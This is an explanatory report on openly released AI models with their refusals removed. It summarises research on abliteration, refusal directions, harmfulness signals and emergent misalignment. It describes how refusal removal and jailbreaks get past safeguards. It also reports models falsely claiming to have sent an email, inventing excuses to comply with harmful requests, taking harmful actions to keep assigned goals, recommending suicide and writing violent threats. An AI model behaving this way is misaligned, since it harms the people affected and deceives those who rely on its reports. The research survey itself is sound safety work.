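# Harm potential of openly released AI models with their safeguards removed

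## What are the safeguards of an openly released model, and what does removing them mean?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have all published such models, and researchers and companies use them because they run on private machines and are easy to adapt to specialized tasks. Developers usually add safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Someone who has the parameters can remove some safeguards by running the model without them, and others by altering the model itself. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have altered thousands of text models to remove their safeguards.

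Removing safeguards matters more as the models improve. On cyber tasks, recent open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

### What the download contains

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares them to knobs and dials in a machine. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, has 320 billion of them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting these numbers until it produces the output they want. The same set of numbers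 holds everything the model has learned, both facts and how to behave.

Open-weight is not quite the same as open source. Developers of open-weight models mostly keep their training data and training code private, and some attach restrictive licences, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report describes a range of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chatbots and paid programming interfaces, to full download.

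A big difference for safety is that users can download an open model. A closed model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can read requests and answers, block an account or quickly replace the model. A downloaded model runs on a machine the user owns or rents. It doesn't need an internet connection and sends nothing back to the developer, so the developer can't monitor how it is used.

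The developer of an openly released model cannot withdraw it. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which has over three million downloads a month. It could publish a corrected version, but nobody would have to install it. Hosting platforms can delete their own copies, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual users, but determined users will look for copies that others have saved.

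Few people own hardware that can run a 320-billion-parameter model at a useful speed, so many will use a company that hosts it for them. The host can monitor and filter requests much as the developer would, but users can choose a host that does neither.

### Which safeguards survive the download

Z.ai said it had given GLM-5.3 several layers of protection. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring systems run outside the model, while the training changes the model itself. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external ones. The work needed to remove a safeguard depends on which kind it is.

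The deepest layer, which is not on Z.ai's list, is knowledge that the developer leaves out on purpose. A developer can remove texts about biological weapons, for example, from the training data, so that the model never learns what is in them. Anyone who downloads the model would then have to train the missing knowledge in. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that such filtering can resist this retraining more than ten times as well as defences that developers add afterwards. Casper and colleagues conclude from the existing studies that filtering works well for knowledge of whole fields of science but poorly for simple tendencies, such as using toxic language or refusing harmful requests.

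After a model has learned to predict text, the developer trains it further on demonstrations and human ratings so that it answers ordinary questions helpfully and refuses harmful ones. The tendency to refuse is stored in the model's parameters, so a newly downloaded copy running on a private machine will still refuse some requests.

Refusal removal means changing a model's parameters so that it stops declining requests. Further training can do this by shifting the parameters towards answering. "Abliteration", a family of methods whose name blends "ablation" and "obliteration", instead edits the parameters directly to cancel the internal signal that leads to a refusal. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, traces the idea to a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and colleagues, who found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused.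 Casper and colleagues hold that enough further training will undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make removal laborious.

A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a model's refusals. Unlike refusal removal, it leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the next user meets the same refusals. Closed models are also vulnerable to jailbreaks, though their developers can patch these.

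Input and output filters are separate programs, often small models themselves, that read a request before the main model receives it or an answer before the user does, and block what breaks the rules. The French company Mistral released one such filter, Shieldstral, as an open-weight classifier for text and images. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes it as part of an effort to add guardrails from the outside. Anyone who downloads a model can choose not to run the filter. The UK AI Security Institute still considers filters useful on open-weight models because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misuse and give companies something to build into their products.

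A host's monitoring is the outermost layer of safeguards. It includes identity checks on customers, logs of what they ask, and the power to close their accounts. All of this is part of the hosting service, so none of it comes with the downloaded weights.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and let only selected security partners use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use or change. After that, screening and monitoring applied only when people used the model through Z.ai's own service or another host that had chosen to install similar safeguards.

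The trained refusals were the only safeguards included in the download, and they seem to have been weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks. They concluded that the model came "without meaningful safeguards", but they work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Their conclusion doesn't necessarily contradict Z.ai's list, since most of what Z.ai listed was never going to be in the download.

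The term "content filter" fits the separate programs, and Bengio and colleagues and the UK AI Security Institute use it that way. People often use it for trained refusals as well, and say that a modified model has had its filters taken off. This is misleading because removing refusals changes the model itself and may change other behaviour too, whereas switching off a filter leaves the model as it was. It also suggests that a complete, uncensored model was there all along, when the same training that taught the model to refuse also shaped how it answers everything else.

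### Capability, compliance and regard for harm

Arguments about modified models tend to conflate three properties. The first is capability, which is what a model can do. The second is compliance, which is whether it does what the user asks, and complying is the bad outcome when the request is harmful. The third is whether harm to people affects how the model acts.

A model can comply with every harmful request and still fail most of the time at a hard task. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, after they had removed its safety restrictions, it complied with every harmful request. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also reports capability and compliance separately. It compares the earlier model's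 capabilities with those of named closed models and calls its performance on safeguards and security "mixed".

Removing a model's refusals makes it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, but teaches it nothing new. Malicious fine-tuning, further training meant to make a model as capable as possible at harmful tasks, raises both compliance and capability, but takes more skill and better data.

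What a malicious person gains from a model depends on what the model can do, whether it refuses, and what that person could have done without it. This gain is called uplift, meaning how much further someone gets with the model than with the other means available. A model gives no uplift if it always refuses, however much it knows, or if it answers everything but knows no more than a search engine would turn up in the same time. Marginal risk is the same comparison for society as a whole, meaning how much danger a release or modification adds to what existing models and sources already allow. Bengio and colleagues warn that many small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one.

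Regard for harm is harder to measure, and most tests leave it out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates the capabilities of AI systems from their propensities, meaning how often and why the systems use those capabilities, although it does so when discussing loss of human control rather than misuse. Compliance and regard for harm are both propensities. Regard for harm here describes only behaviour and implies nothing about whether a model feels or cares. Refusal is its most visible sign, but a model may also comply and add a warning, or choose the safer of two ways to do a job. A model that works as an agent, taking actions on a computer by itself, may leave alone a file that somebody else needs. Refusal removal targets only refusals, and there is evidence that a model can still recognise harm after it stops refusing.

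### Three kinds of modified model

One way to sort modified models is by how they treat harm. A refusal-stripped model is a safety-trained model that no longer refuses requests. It may still recognise harm, and it otherwise behaves much as it did before. A harm-indifferent model gives no weight to harm to people, whether or not anyone asks for harm. A harm-seeking model proposes or causes harm without being asked.

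Suppose a landlord asks for a letter that falsely tells an elderly tenant the city has condemned the building and she must be out by Friday. An intact model declines, and may offer to write an honest letter proposing money for an early move. A refusal-stripped model writes the letter, but may add that the claim is false, that the tenant could end up with nowhere to go and that the landlord could end up in court. A harm-indifferent model writes the letter as it would any other, and mentions the legal risk to the landlord only if it bears on the task. A harm-seeking model writes the letter and also suggests turning off her heating.

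On this request, the refusal-stripped and the harm-indifferent model may well produce the same letter, so a test that only counts refusals would give them the same score. Their behavior differs when nobody has asked for anything harmful. If the landlord merely says that the flat should be empty by June, the refusal-stripped model will probably suggest notice periods and a payment, as the intact model would. The harm-indifferent model will suggest the false letter if that looks like the quickest way to empty the flat. The difference therefore matters even to users who mean no harm, and it matters more when a model acts as an agent and chooses its own means.

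A helpful-only model is a version that a developer trains to follow instructions without training it to refuse, often to test what the model can do without refusals. It complies much as a refusal-stripped model does, but it never had refusals to remove, and any regard for harm it shows must come from the text it first learned from and the examples of good help that followed. It could have a fair amount of that regard or very little, so a helpful-only model may fall anywhere between refusal-stripped and harm-indifferent.

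The three kinds lie on a scale, and real models can fall between them. Even compliance is usually partial. Stokel-Walker writes that the maker of one abliterated version of GLM-5.3 claims it still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing more. If he is right, every model made this way is a plain refusal-stripped one.

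Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism research centre, told NPR about seeing some abliterated models in use that cheerfully called a plan to build a bomb a great idea. Such models do more than answer, though they aren't harm-seeking in the full sense because they didn't propose the bomb. They may be indifferent to harm, or they may just be flattering the user. Training on human ratings makes many chatbots prone to praise whatever the user suggests, and a model without refusals can praise a bomb plan too. Anecdotes aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, but the effect on a lonely person with a violent plan may be much the same either way.

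Hosting platforms already have to decide how to handle such models, with little information to guide them. In October 2026 Hugging Face, a site where people publish open-weight models, took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose title advertised it for offensive cyber use. According to Stokel-Walker, the company left up another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same maker, which users can access only after accepting a set of conditions, and did not explain the difference. Whether it was sensible to treat the two models differently depends on how much danger each kind of modified model adds to what people can already do, and on what lawmakers, hosting platforms and developers should do about each.

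## What does a model keep when its refusals are removed?

Abliteration grew out of an experiment on 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) switched off one feature of each model's internal activity, and the models then answered harmful requests. The edit might have destroyed the models' ability to tell that a request is harmful, or the models might still have been able to tell but stopped refusing. The experiment didn't settle which explanation was right, and much of the later research has addressed this question.

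### The refusal direction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, and revises the list layer by layer. Researchers picture each list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Concepts often correspond to directions in that space, and the further a point lies along a direction, the more strongly the text expresses the concept.

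Arditi and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activations that separated harmful requests from harmless ones just before the model began its answer. Models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when they erased this direction, and refused harmless ones when they added it. One model declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Abliteration makes the erasure permanent by changing the model's parameters so that it no longer produces activity along this direction.

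The edit only slightly reduced the models' abilities. Llama 3 70B's score fell from 79.9% to 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge and from 91.2% to 90.8% on school mathematics. Scores fell more on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, dropping by one to three and a half points in the largest model of every family. Arditi and colleagues thought this made sense because the test includes questions on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss. In a preliminary check, they found no change in the models' personality in chat. They named the "refusal direction" for its effect, and acknowledged that it might really represent "harm" or "danger".

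Later work found more than one refusal direction. Besides refusing harmful requests, models decline questions that lack necessary information or call for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, using three models with seven to nine billion parameters. In one of them, Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect. The model refused more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details.

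Erasing a direction had more selective effects. Without the safety direction, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities. Erasing a direction computed from all the categories together suppressed these refusals too. So two abliterated versions of the same model may keep different refusals. For example, if asked to book a flight, which neither can do, one may still decline while the other falsely reports that it has booked one.

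### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) investigated what the refusal direction means. They read a model's activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, the short fixed text that software adds to signal the start of the model's turn.

The model usually refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so its mistakes help show whether its activations track harmfulness or refusal. At the end of the request, the activations for harmful requests that it answered were close to those for harmful requests that it refused. By the end of the template, they were close to those for harmless requests that it answered. The activations for harmless requests that it refused shifted in the opposite direction. The activations thus seem to separate requests first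 by harmfulness and, a few tokens later, by whether the model will answer.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier position. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. They then tried steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, as the model runs. Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone couldn't show that the two directions represented different things.

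They therefore designed a "reply inversion" test. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A push towards recognising harm should then produce "Certainly", and a push towards refusing should produce "No". For a request about making a cake, the model normally replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, the model normally replied "Certainly". Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the reply to "No".

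Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes how a model assesses a request, while the refusal direction directly triggers words of refusal. The first claim is well supported and the second is plausible, but the test can't show that the model's assessment of harm stays intact when the refusal direction is applied, because a direction that makes a model say "No" will produce that answer for both the cake and the bomb, whatever the model would otherwise have concluded.

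Their fine-tuning experiment is more relevant to modified models. They trained models to accept harmful requests and found that the harmfulness signal "remained largely unchanged". Some jailbreaks similarly lowered the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed high. *HARC* (2026) also reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions are separable, and proposes training that couples them so that a model that detects harm is more likely to refuse.

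Even training on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals, and companies routinely do such training to adapt models to their own work. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, examined 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. None of the training data was harmful, but in 84 versions compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B originally declined to explain how to rob a bank, but one fine-tuned version began to plan the robbery.

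Cao and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers that read activations, to test whether these models still represented the harm in a request. They fitted each probe to an original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probes classified at least 97.7% of requests correctly in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. At the end of the template, versions that had become more compliant kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% for versions that still refused. The requests that a model answered had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

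The near-perfect scores somewhat overstate how well the probes detect harm. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the probes could pick up on differences between the collections as well as on harm. On requests from other sources, the probes did worse even on the original models. The more compliant versions kept 84% of the separation at the end of these requests and 46% at the end of the template, so the contrast between the two positions remained.

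### Three routes to the same compliance

In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) asked modified models directly whether requests were harmful. They modified Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in three ways each. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate harmful answers. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers, a second model scored how badly they broke a safety policy, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Abliteration suppressed the refusal direction.

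A judge model rated the answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. All three routes brought both models close to 5, so on this measure alone the six modified models look interchangeable. Tests of ability separate them:

| Version | Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | School maths (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
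| Qwen, original | 45.5 | 83.8 | 85.4 | 68.9 | 62.9 |
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 47.4 | 83.7 | 84.1 | 66.8 | 60.0 |
| Qwen, abliteration | 45.2 | 84.7 | 84.8 | 69.5 | 60.2 |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 37.6 | 74.6 | 71.3 | 24.9 | 45.9 |
| Llama, original | 51.8 | 76.9 | 68.3 | 60.3 | 55.0 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 48.6 | 77.5 | 68.9 | 60.9 | 45.0 |
| Llama, abliteration | 52.2 | 77.0 | 66.5 | 60.9 | 50.8 |
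| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 32.5 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 23.6 | 41.4 |

Abliteration and reinforcement learning left most scores close to the original. Supervised fine-tuning damaged the models' abilities broadly, and the fine-tuned Llama could no longer write working code or solve school maths problems. This also made it less useful for harm. On a benchmark that tests whether harmful answers are valid as well as compliant, the fine-tuned Llama succeeded on 31% of prompts, compared with 60% for the abliterated Llama.

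Supervised fine-tuning does not necessarily ruin a model. Arditi and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on malicious examples undid refusals with minimal loss of ability. The score of zero in coding may be due more to this particular run than to the method. Kabir and Tiganj note that they did not match the training settings of the two learned routes, and that stopping the supervised runs earlier would have reduced both the damage and the compliance. They also did not repeat any run with a different random seed.

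Kabir and Tiganj then ran what they call a self-audit, in which they asked each model to rate a harmful request rather than carry it out. The model rated how far the request violated policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. The reinforcement-trained models gave about the same ratings as the originals, even though they would carry out the same requests when asked. The supervised models' ratings fell sharply. Abliterated Llama's ratings stayed close to the original's, while abliterated Qwen's fell, but less than the supervised models' did.

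To test whether this retained recognition ever affects what the model does, the researchers put a short safety reflection before each harmful request, with instructions to consider whether the request was unsafe, whether a safe assistant should refuse it and whether an answer would enable harm. In the reinforcement-trained models, the harmfulness score fell from 5.00 to 1.00, the lowest possible, in Qwen and from 5.00 to 2.70 in Llama. In the abliterated models, it fell moderately in Qwen and further in Llama.

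Kabir and Tiganj call the effect on the supervised models "negligible" and attribute this to the models having lost their internal representation of safety violations. Their figures support this for Qwen, whose score fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. But supervised Llama's score fell from 4.9 to 2.5, a slightly larger drop than the reinforcement-trained Llama's, and ended lower. Only the Qwen results therefore support the claim that reinforcement learning leaves a model uniquely open to reflection. Supervised Llama may have been so damaged that a longer prompt produced muddled answers, which a judge would also score as less harmful, or it may have recognised more harm than its self-audit suggested.

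Kabir and Tiganj also tried to repair the models by restoring the original refusal direction in their activations. This brought back much of the refusal behavior in abliterated models, some in those trained with reinforcement learning, and almost none in those trained with supervised learning. The results suggest that abliteration is a fairly local change.

Removing refusals can also weaken a model's ability to recognize harm. On ToxiGen, which tests whether a model can identify hateful statements, abliterated Qwen scored 68.4%, compared with 83.4% for the original, while abliterated Llama lost only two points. Both lost about four points on a test of everyday moral judgement. The reinforcement-trained Llama did worse on that test, and fell from 87.0% to 70.2% on a related test about virtues, even though its self-audit was almost unchanged. How much harm recognition survives seems to depend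 on the model and on how it is tested.

Asking a model about itself is even less informative. Modified Qwen models generally rated themselves very likely to refuse harmful requests, but they complied with such requests in the other tests. Several of the modified Llama models described themselves as more compliant than a typical safe assistant, but so did the original Llama.

### Capability-blind compliance

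A model that has learned never to decline may also stop admitting what it can't do. Kabir and Tiganj call this capability-blind compliance. When they asked Qwen to send an email, which it had no means of doing, the original version said it couldn't. The abliterated and supervised versions claimed to have sent it. The reinforcement-trained version wrote the email without mentioning that it couldn't send it.

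They measured a related failure by asking each model about things that don't exist and counting how often it made up information. The original Llama did so 16% of the time. The rate was 97% after reinforcement learning and 98% after supervised fine-tuning. Abliterated Llama had a rate of 12.5%, slightly better than the original. Qwen's rate was already high at 61% for the original model, and it was 75.5% after abliteration and 99% after reinforcement learning.

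Reinforcement training that removes a model's safety refusals can also stop it from admitting that it can't do a task, probably because the training rewards compliance and never rewards an honest "I can't". Abliteration removes the direction in the model's activations associated with safety refusals, without teaching the model to comply with tasks it can't do. This fits the finding by Joad and colleagues that refusals for lack of ability partly survive abliteration.

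Fabrication makes a modified model less reliable for everyone, including people who want to use it for harm. Someone who can't check a chemical procedure or a piece of code can't tell whether the model invented it. But fabrication isn't a dependable safeguard, because further training can reduce it. Kabir and Tiganj trained the models a little further, rewarding them for acknowledging their limits. The fabrication rate fell to 2% in Llama and 79% in Qwen, and the models remained almost as compliant with harmful requests as before. Evidently, a model can become more honest about its abilities without becoming much less willing to help with harm.

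### Side effects on ordinary decisions

Tool developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann described refusal removal as turning a model into an answering machine and nothing more, and ability scores mostly support him. But a model can keep its abilities and still make different decisions. Fafuła (2026) tested for this in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, using a task that gives a model nothing to refuse.

The models played the research director of an investment fund. They read a set of analysts' briefs and a debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then bet on whether its share price would rise or fall. Weekly price movements are nearly random, so a consistent difference between two models would reflect their inclinations rather than skill. Fafuła compared the original and abliterated versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B on 60 companies over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each decision.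 This produced 21,600 decisions, and the original models never refused to make one.

The abliterated models made more optimistic market forecasts than the originals. Given identical evidence, abliterated Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. The gap appeared both in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell. Neither version of either model showed any skill at prediction.

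Fafuła also had the models write a one-sentence criticism of each decision. After abliteration, words expressing uncertainty fell from 3.7 to 2.7 per hundred words in Gemma's sentences and from 3.5 to 1.3 in Qwen's. The sentences also grew longer and contained more concessions such as "although". On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. The drop in Gemma was statistically clear but tiny. One would expect confidence to move the same way in both models if abliteration simply made them speak more freely.

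The rise in optimism is the most solid of these results, because Fafuła predicted it in writing before collecting the data. The list of uncertainty words came afterwards. Another prediction, that abliterated models would report low confidence less often, failed. One maker produced both abliterated models by a procedure that is not fully public, so the shift may partly reflect that maker's method. The experiment used one task in one language. Arditi and colleagues had found no change of personality in a preliminary check, though they tested older models.

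Fafuła suggests that the optimism may be part of a general shift towards positivity or agreeableness. Such a shift could help explain Samuel Hunter's anecdote about abliterated models that cheerfully praised a plan to build a bomb, but nobody has tested this. Businesses that use an abliterated model because the original refuses too much already have reason to retest the abliterated model on their ordinary work.

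### From recognising harm to having regard for it

If a model still recognises harm after it stops refusing, that doesn't show that it still has some regard for harm, in the sense that harm to people affects what it does. A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. Cao and colleagues illustrated this with a control probe that read whether a request was longer than average. In the original models, the probe ranked a long request above a short one about nine times out of ten, but this isn't evidence that the models have any regard for length.

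The harmfulness signal also doesn't come from safety training. Cao and colleagues cite two other groups who found it in base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. This is unsurprising, since it is hard to predict the next line of a crime report without some grasp of what hurts people. The signal's survival therefore can't show that anything safety training added has survived. A model indifferent to harm could have the same signal and ignore it, and the signal would be useful to a model that sought to cause harm.

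The signal may also be less reliable than the first results suggested. Zhao and colleagues used it to build a detector called Latent Guard, and reported that on Qwen2 it identified 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion, against 17.8% for a dedicated safety filter. But *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that Latent Guard caught about 23% of harmful requests when it used the signal at the end of the request, where the signal should reflect harm rather than refusal. The models' own refusals caught about ten percentage points more at the same rate of false alarms.

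A better argument that some regard for harm remains is that the harmfulness signal may still influence behaviour after abliteration. Zhao and colleagues made intact models refuse by strengthening this signal. Abliteration cuts the main path from the signal to refusal, but it may leave other paths, such as those that lead a model to add a warning or pick the safer of two methods. The reflection experiment also shows that the path to refusal can partly reopen.

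But besides reminding the models of harm, the reflection prompt asked whether a safe assistant should refuse, and a very compliant model might take that as a hint to refuse. The fall in harmfulness would then be another result of compliance rather than of any regard for harm. The models also needed the reminder to become less harmful. A company that hosts a modified model can add one to every conversation, but a malicious user who runs the model privately won't.

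Models that reason in writing before they answer might generate their own reminder. Recognition would then matter more in current models than in the small ones Kabir and Tiganj tested, unless removing refusals also changes the reasoning. Cao and colleagues exclude reasoning models from their claims about behaviour, and none of the models in their experiment had more than 32 billion parameters, a tenth of the number in GLM-5.3.

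The most direct test would give an original model and its abliterated version an ordinary goal with no harmful request, such as the landlord's wish to have a flat empty by June, and offer a quick method that hurts someone and a slower one that doesn't. If the two versions chose the harmful method equally often, the edit would have removed refusals but left regard for harm roughly unchanged. Fafuła's experiment comes closest to this test. It found changed decisions in a task without harmful requests, but those decisions were bets on a share price and hurt nobody. For now, the reason to class abliterated models as refusal-stripped rather than harm-indifferent is that the edit changes fairly little else. This evidence is indirect and comes mostly from small models.

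## What is a model with no regard for harm, and how does one arise?

Researchers have to judge from a model's behaviour whether it is indifferent to harm, because they can't observe indifference directly. Four behaviours might count as evidence, though a merely obedient model will show some of them too: the model fails to judge harm when someone asks it to, gives no warnings, picks harmful ways to reach harmless goals, or proposes harm that nobody wanted.

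### Tests for indifference

The easiest way to test a model's regard for harm is to ask it whether requests are harmful, but a model that obeys harmful requests can still pass. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, examined models that developers had trained further to reason about maths, science and code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to less than 5% of a standard set of harmful requests. Afterwards they did so for 60% to 95%, yet when asked whether the same requests were safe, they correctly called 95% to 99% of them unsafe. Failing this test is some evidence of indifference, because a model that can't recognise harm can't reliably take it into account. But since a model can recognise harm and still ignore it, passing is much weaker evidence that the model has regard for harm.

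Missing warnings are weak evidence that a model has no regard for harm. Someone may have trained the model to answer without comment, or told it to be brief. And a model that adds a warning to a plan may still help carry it out.

The choice of means is more informative, because obedience can't fully explain a harmful choice that the user never requested. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, found a way to measure such choices in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. They first asked it many times which of two goals would be worse to lose, and which of two harms was more severe. From the answers they placed every goal and every harm on a scale, with short delays and routine disruptions near the bottom and 100 deaths near the top. Then they gave the model a goal that it could keep only by doing one of the harms, so that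 it had to do the harm or refuse and lose the goal. Its leaning towards the harmful option was roughly a sum:

leaning towards harm = constant + a × importance of the goal − b × severity of the harm

This sum explained more than half of the variation in choices that the researchers had kept out of the fitting. A model gives harm no weight when b is zero. Such a model might still rank harms perfectly, since the ranking comes from separate questions, but it would be as ready to cause a hundred deaths as a short delay. In a harm-seeking model b would be negative, so a worse harm would make the option more attractive. Removing refusals would probably raise the constant, because one of the two options is a refusal, but b should stay positive if some regard for harm survives. Jaipersaud and Creager didn't test modified models, so this is only a prediction.

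They also found that a low rate of harmful acts can reflect incompetence rather than concern about harm. The rate is the share of runs in which the model reaches a decision, multiplied by the share of those decisions that are harmful. A model that reaches a decision in one run out of ten, and chooses harm in half of those, has a rate of only 5%. When Qwen2.5-32B worked as an agent in simulated environments, its low rates came mostly from runs in which it never reached a decision, rather than from refusals.

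Obedience can't explain harm that a model proposes unasked, but both indifferent and harm-seeking models may propose it. To tell them apart, we have to ask whether the harm serves any purpose. In an example from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a user needs money quickly. A version of GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. All of these might bring in money, so indifference is enough to explain the answer. For *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked models to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. One version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship. Another wrote that it would hunt the person down with a gun and make them beg before shooting them. This looks much more like harm-seeking,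 because the violence serves no goal that anyone had set.

### Models never trained to avoid harm

The simplest way to make an indifferent model might be to skip the training that teaches it to avoid harm. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied a helpful-only version of GPT-4o made in roughly this way. Its developers removed the safety-related questions and refusals from its training examples, then rewarded it for answering every request.

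On 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour, 7% of the model's answers promoted something harmful, illegal or unethical. In about half of these, a user had asked an innocent question about a problem in their life and the model recommended suicide, with detailed instructions. Most of the rest were unprompted insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. The model otherwise behaved normally, so it doesn't fit the definition of a fully indifferent model, but it clearly offered harmful content that users hadn't asked for.

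The missing safety training is probably only part of the explanation. The developers had also trained the model to answer requests for cruel insults and for instructions on self-harm, and Wang and colleagues think this behavior spread to conversations where nobody wanted such things. When they trained the model further on harmless material written by people, the rate of bad answers rose to as much as three times its original level, though the answers were still mostly of the same kinds. Abliteration doesn't train a model to give harmful answers, so this spread is less likely there, but it is a more serious concern for models whose makers removed refusals by training on harmful answers.

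### Training that wears down the judgement of harm

Further training can also damage a model's ability to recognise harm, as Kabir and Tiganj found when they trained small models to imitate harmful answers. But training can undo refusals without damaging this ability. Yong and Bach's reasoning models, for example, often wrote out how they came to comply. When asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model assumed in its reasoning that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this. In more than 85% of the cases where a model justified complying in this way, its reasoning had also correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal.

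A model with no regard for harm would not need excuses. Written reasoning doesn't always show what drives an answer, but Yong and Bach also examined the internal activity of one of these models. The model's internal signal for how harmful the request seemed fell as the excuses appeared, and strengthening that signal made the model refuse again. Harm evidently still had some influence on what this model did. Adding as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to the training produced a version that refused over 95% of harmful requests.

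Cao and colleagues, who studied models whose refusals had been weakened by harmless training, also found that the harmful requests these models answered were not mainly ones that had been borderline for the original model. On present evidence, ordinary training weakens refusals more easily than it weakens judgement.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to respond to ordinary programming requests with insecure code, without telling users about the security holes. The model then began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the model gave bad answers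 20% of the time on eight questions that the original researchers had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

In one of the original control experiments, researchers trained models on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. These models showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions. Models seem to learn less from the flawed code than from giving it to someone who didn't want it. Training that removes refusals mostly uses examples where the user asks for the harmful content, which may be why models can become very compliant without turning malicious. Results from the helpful-only GPT-4o suggest that this protection is incomplete.

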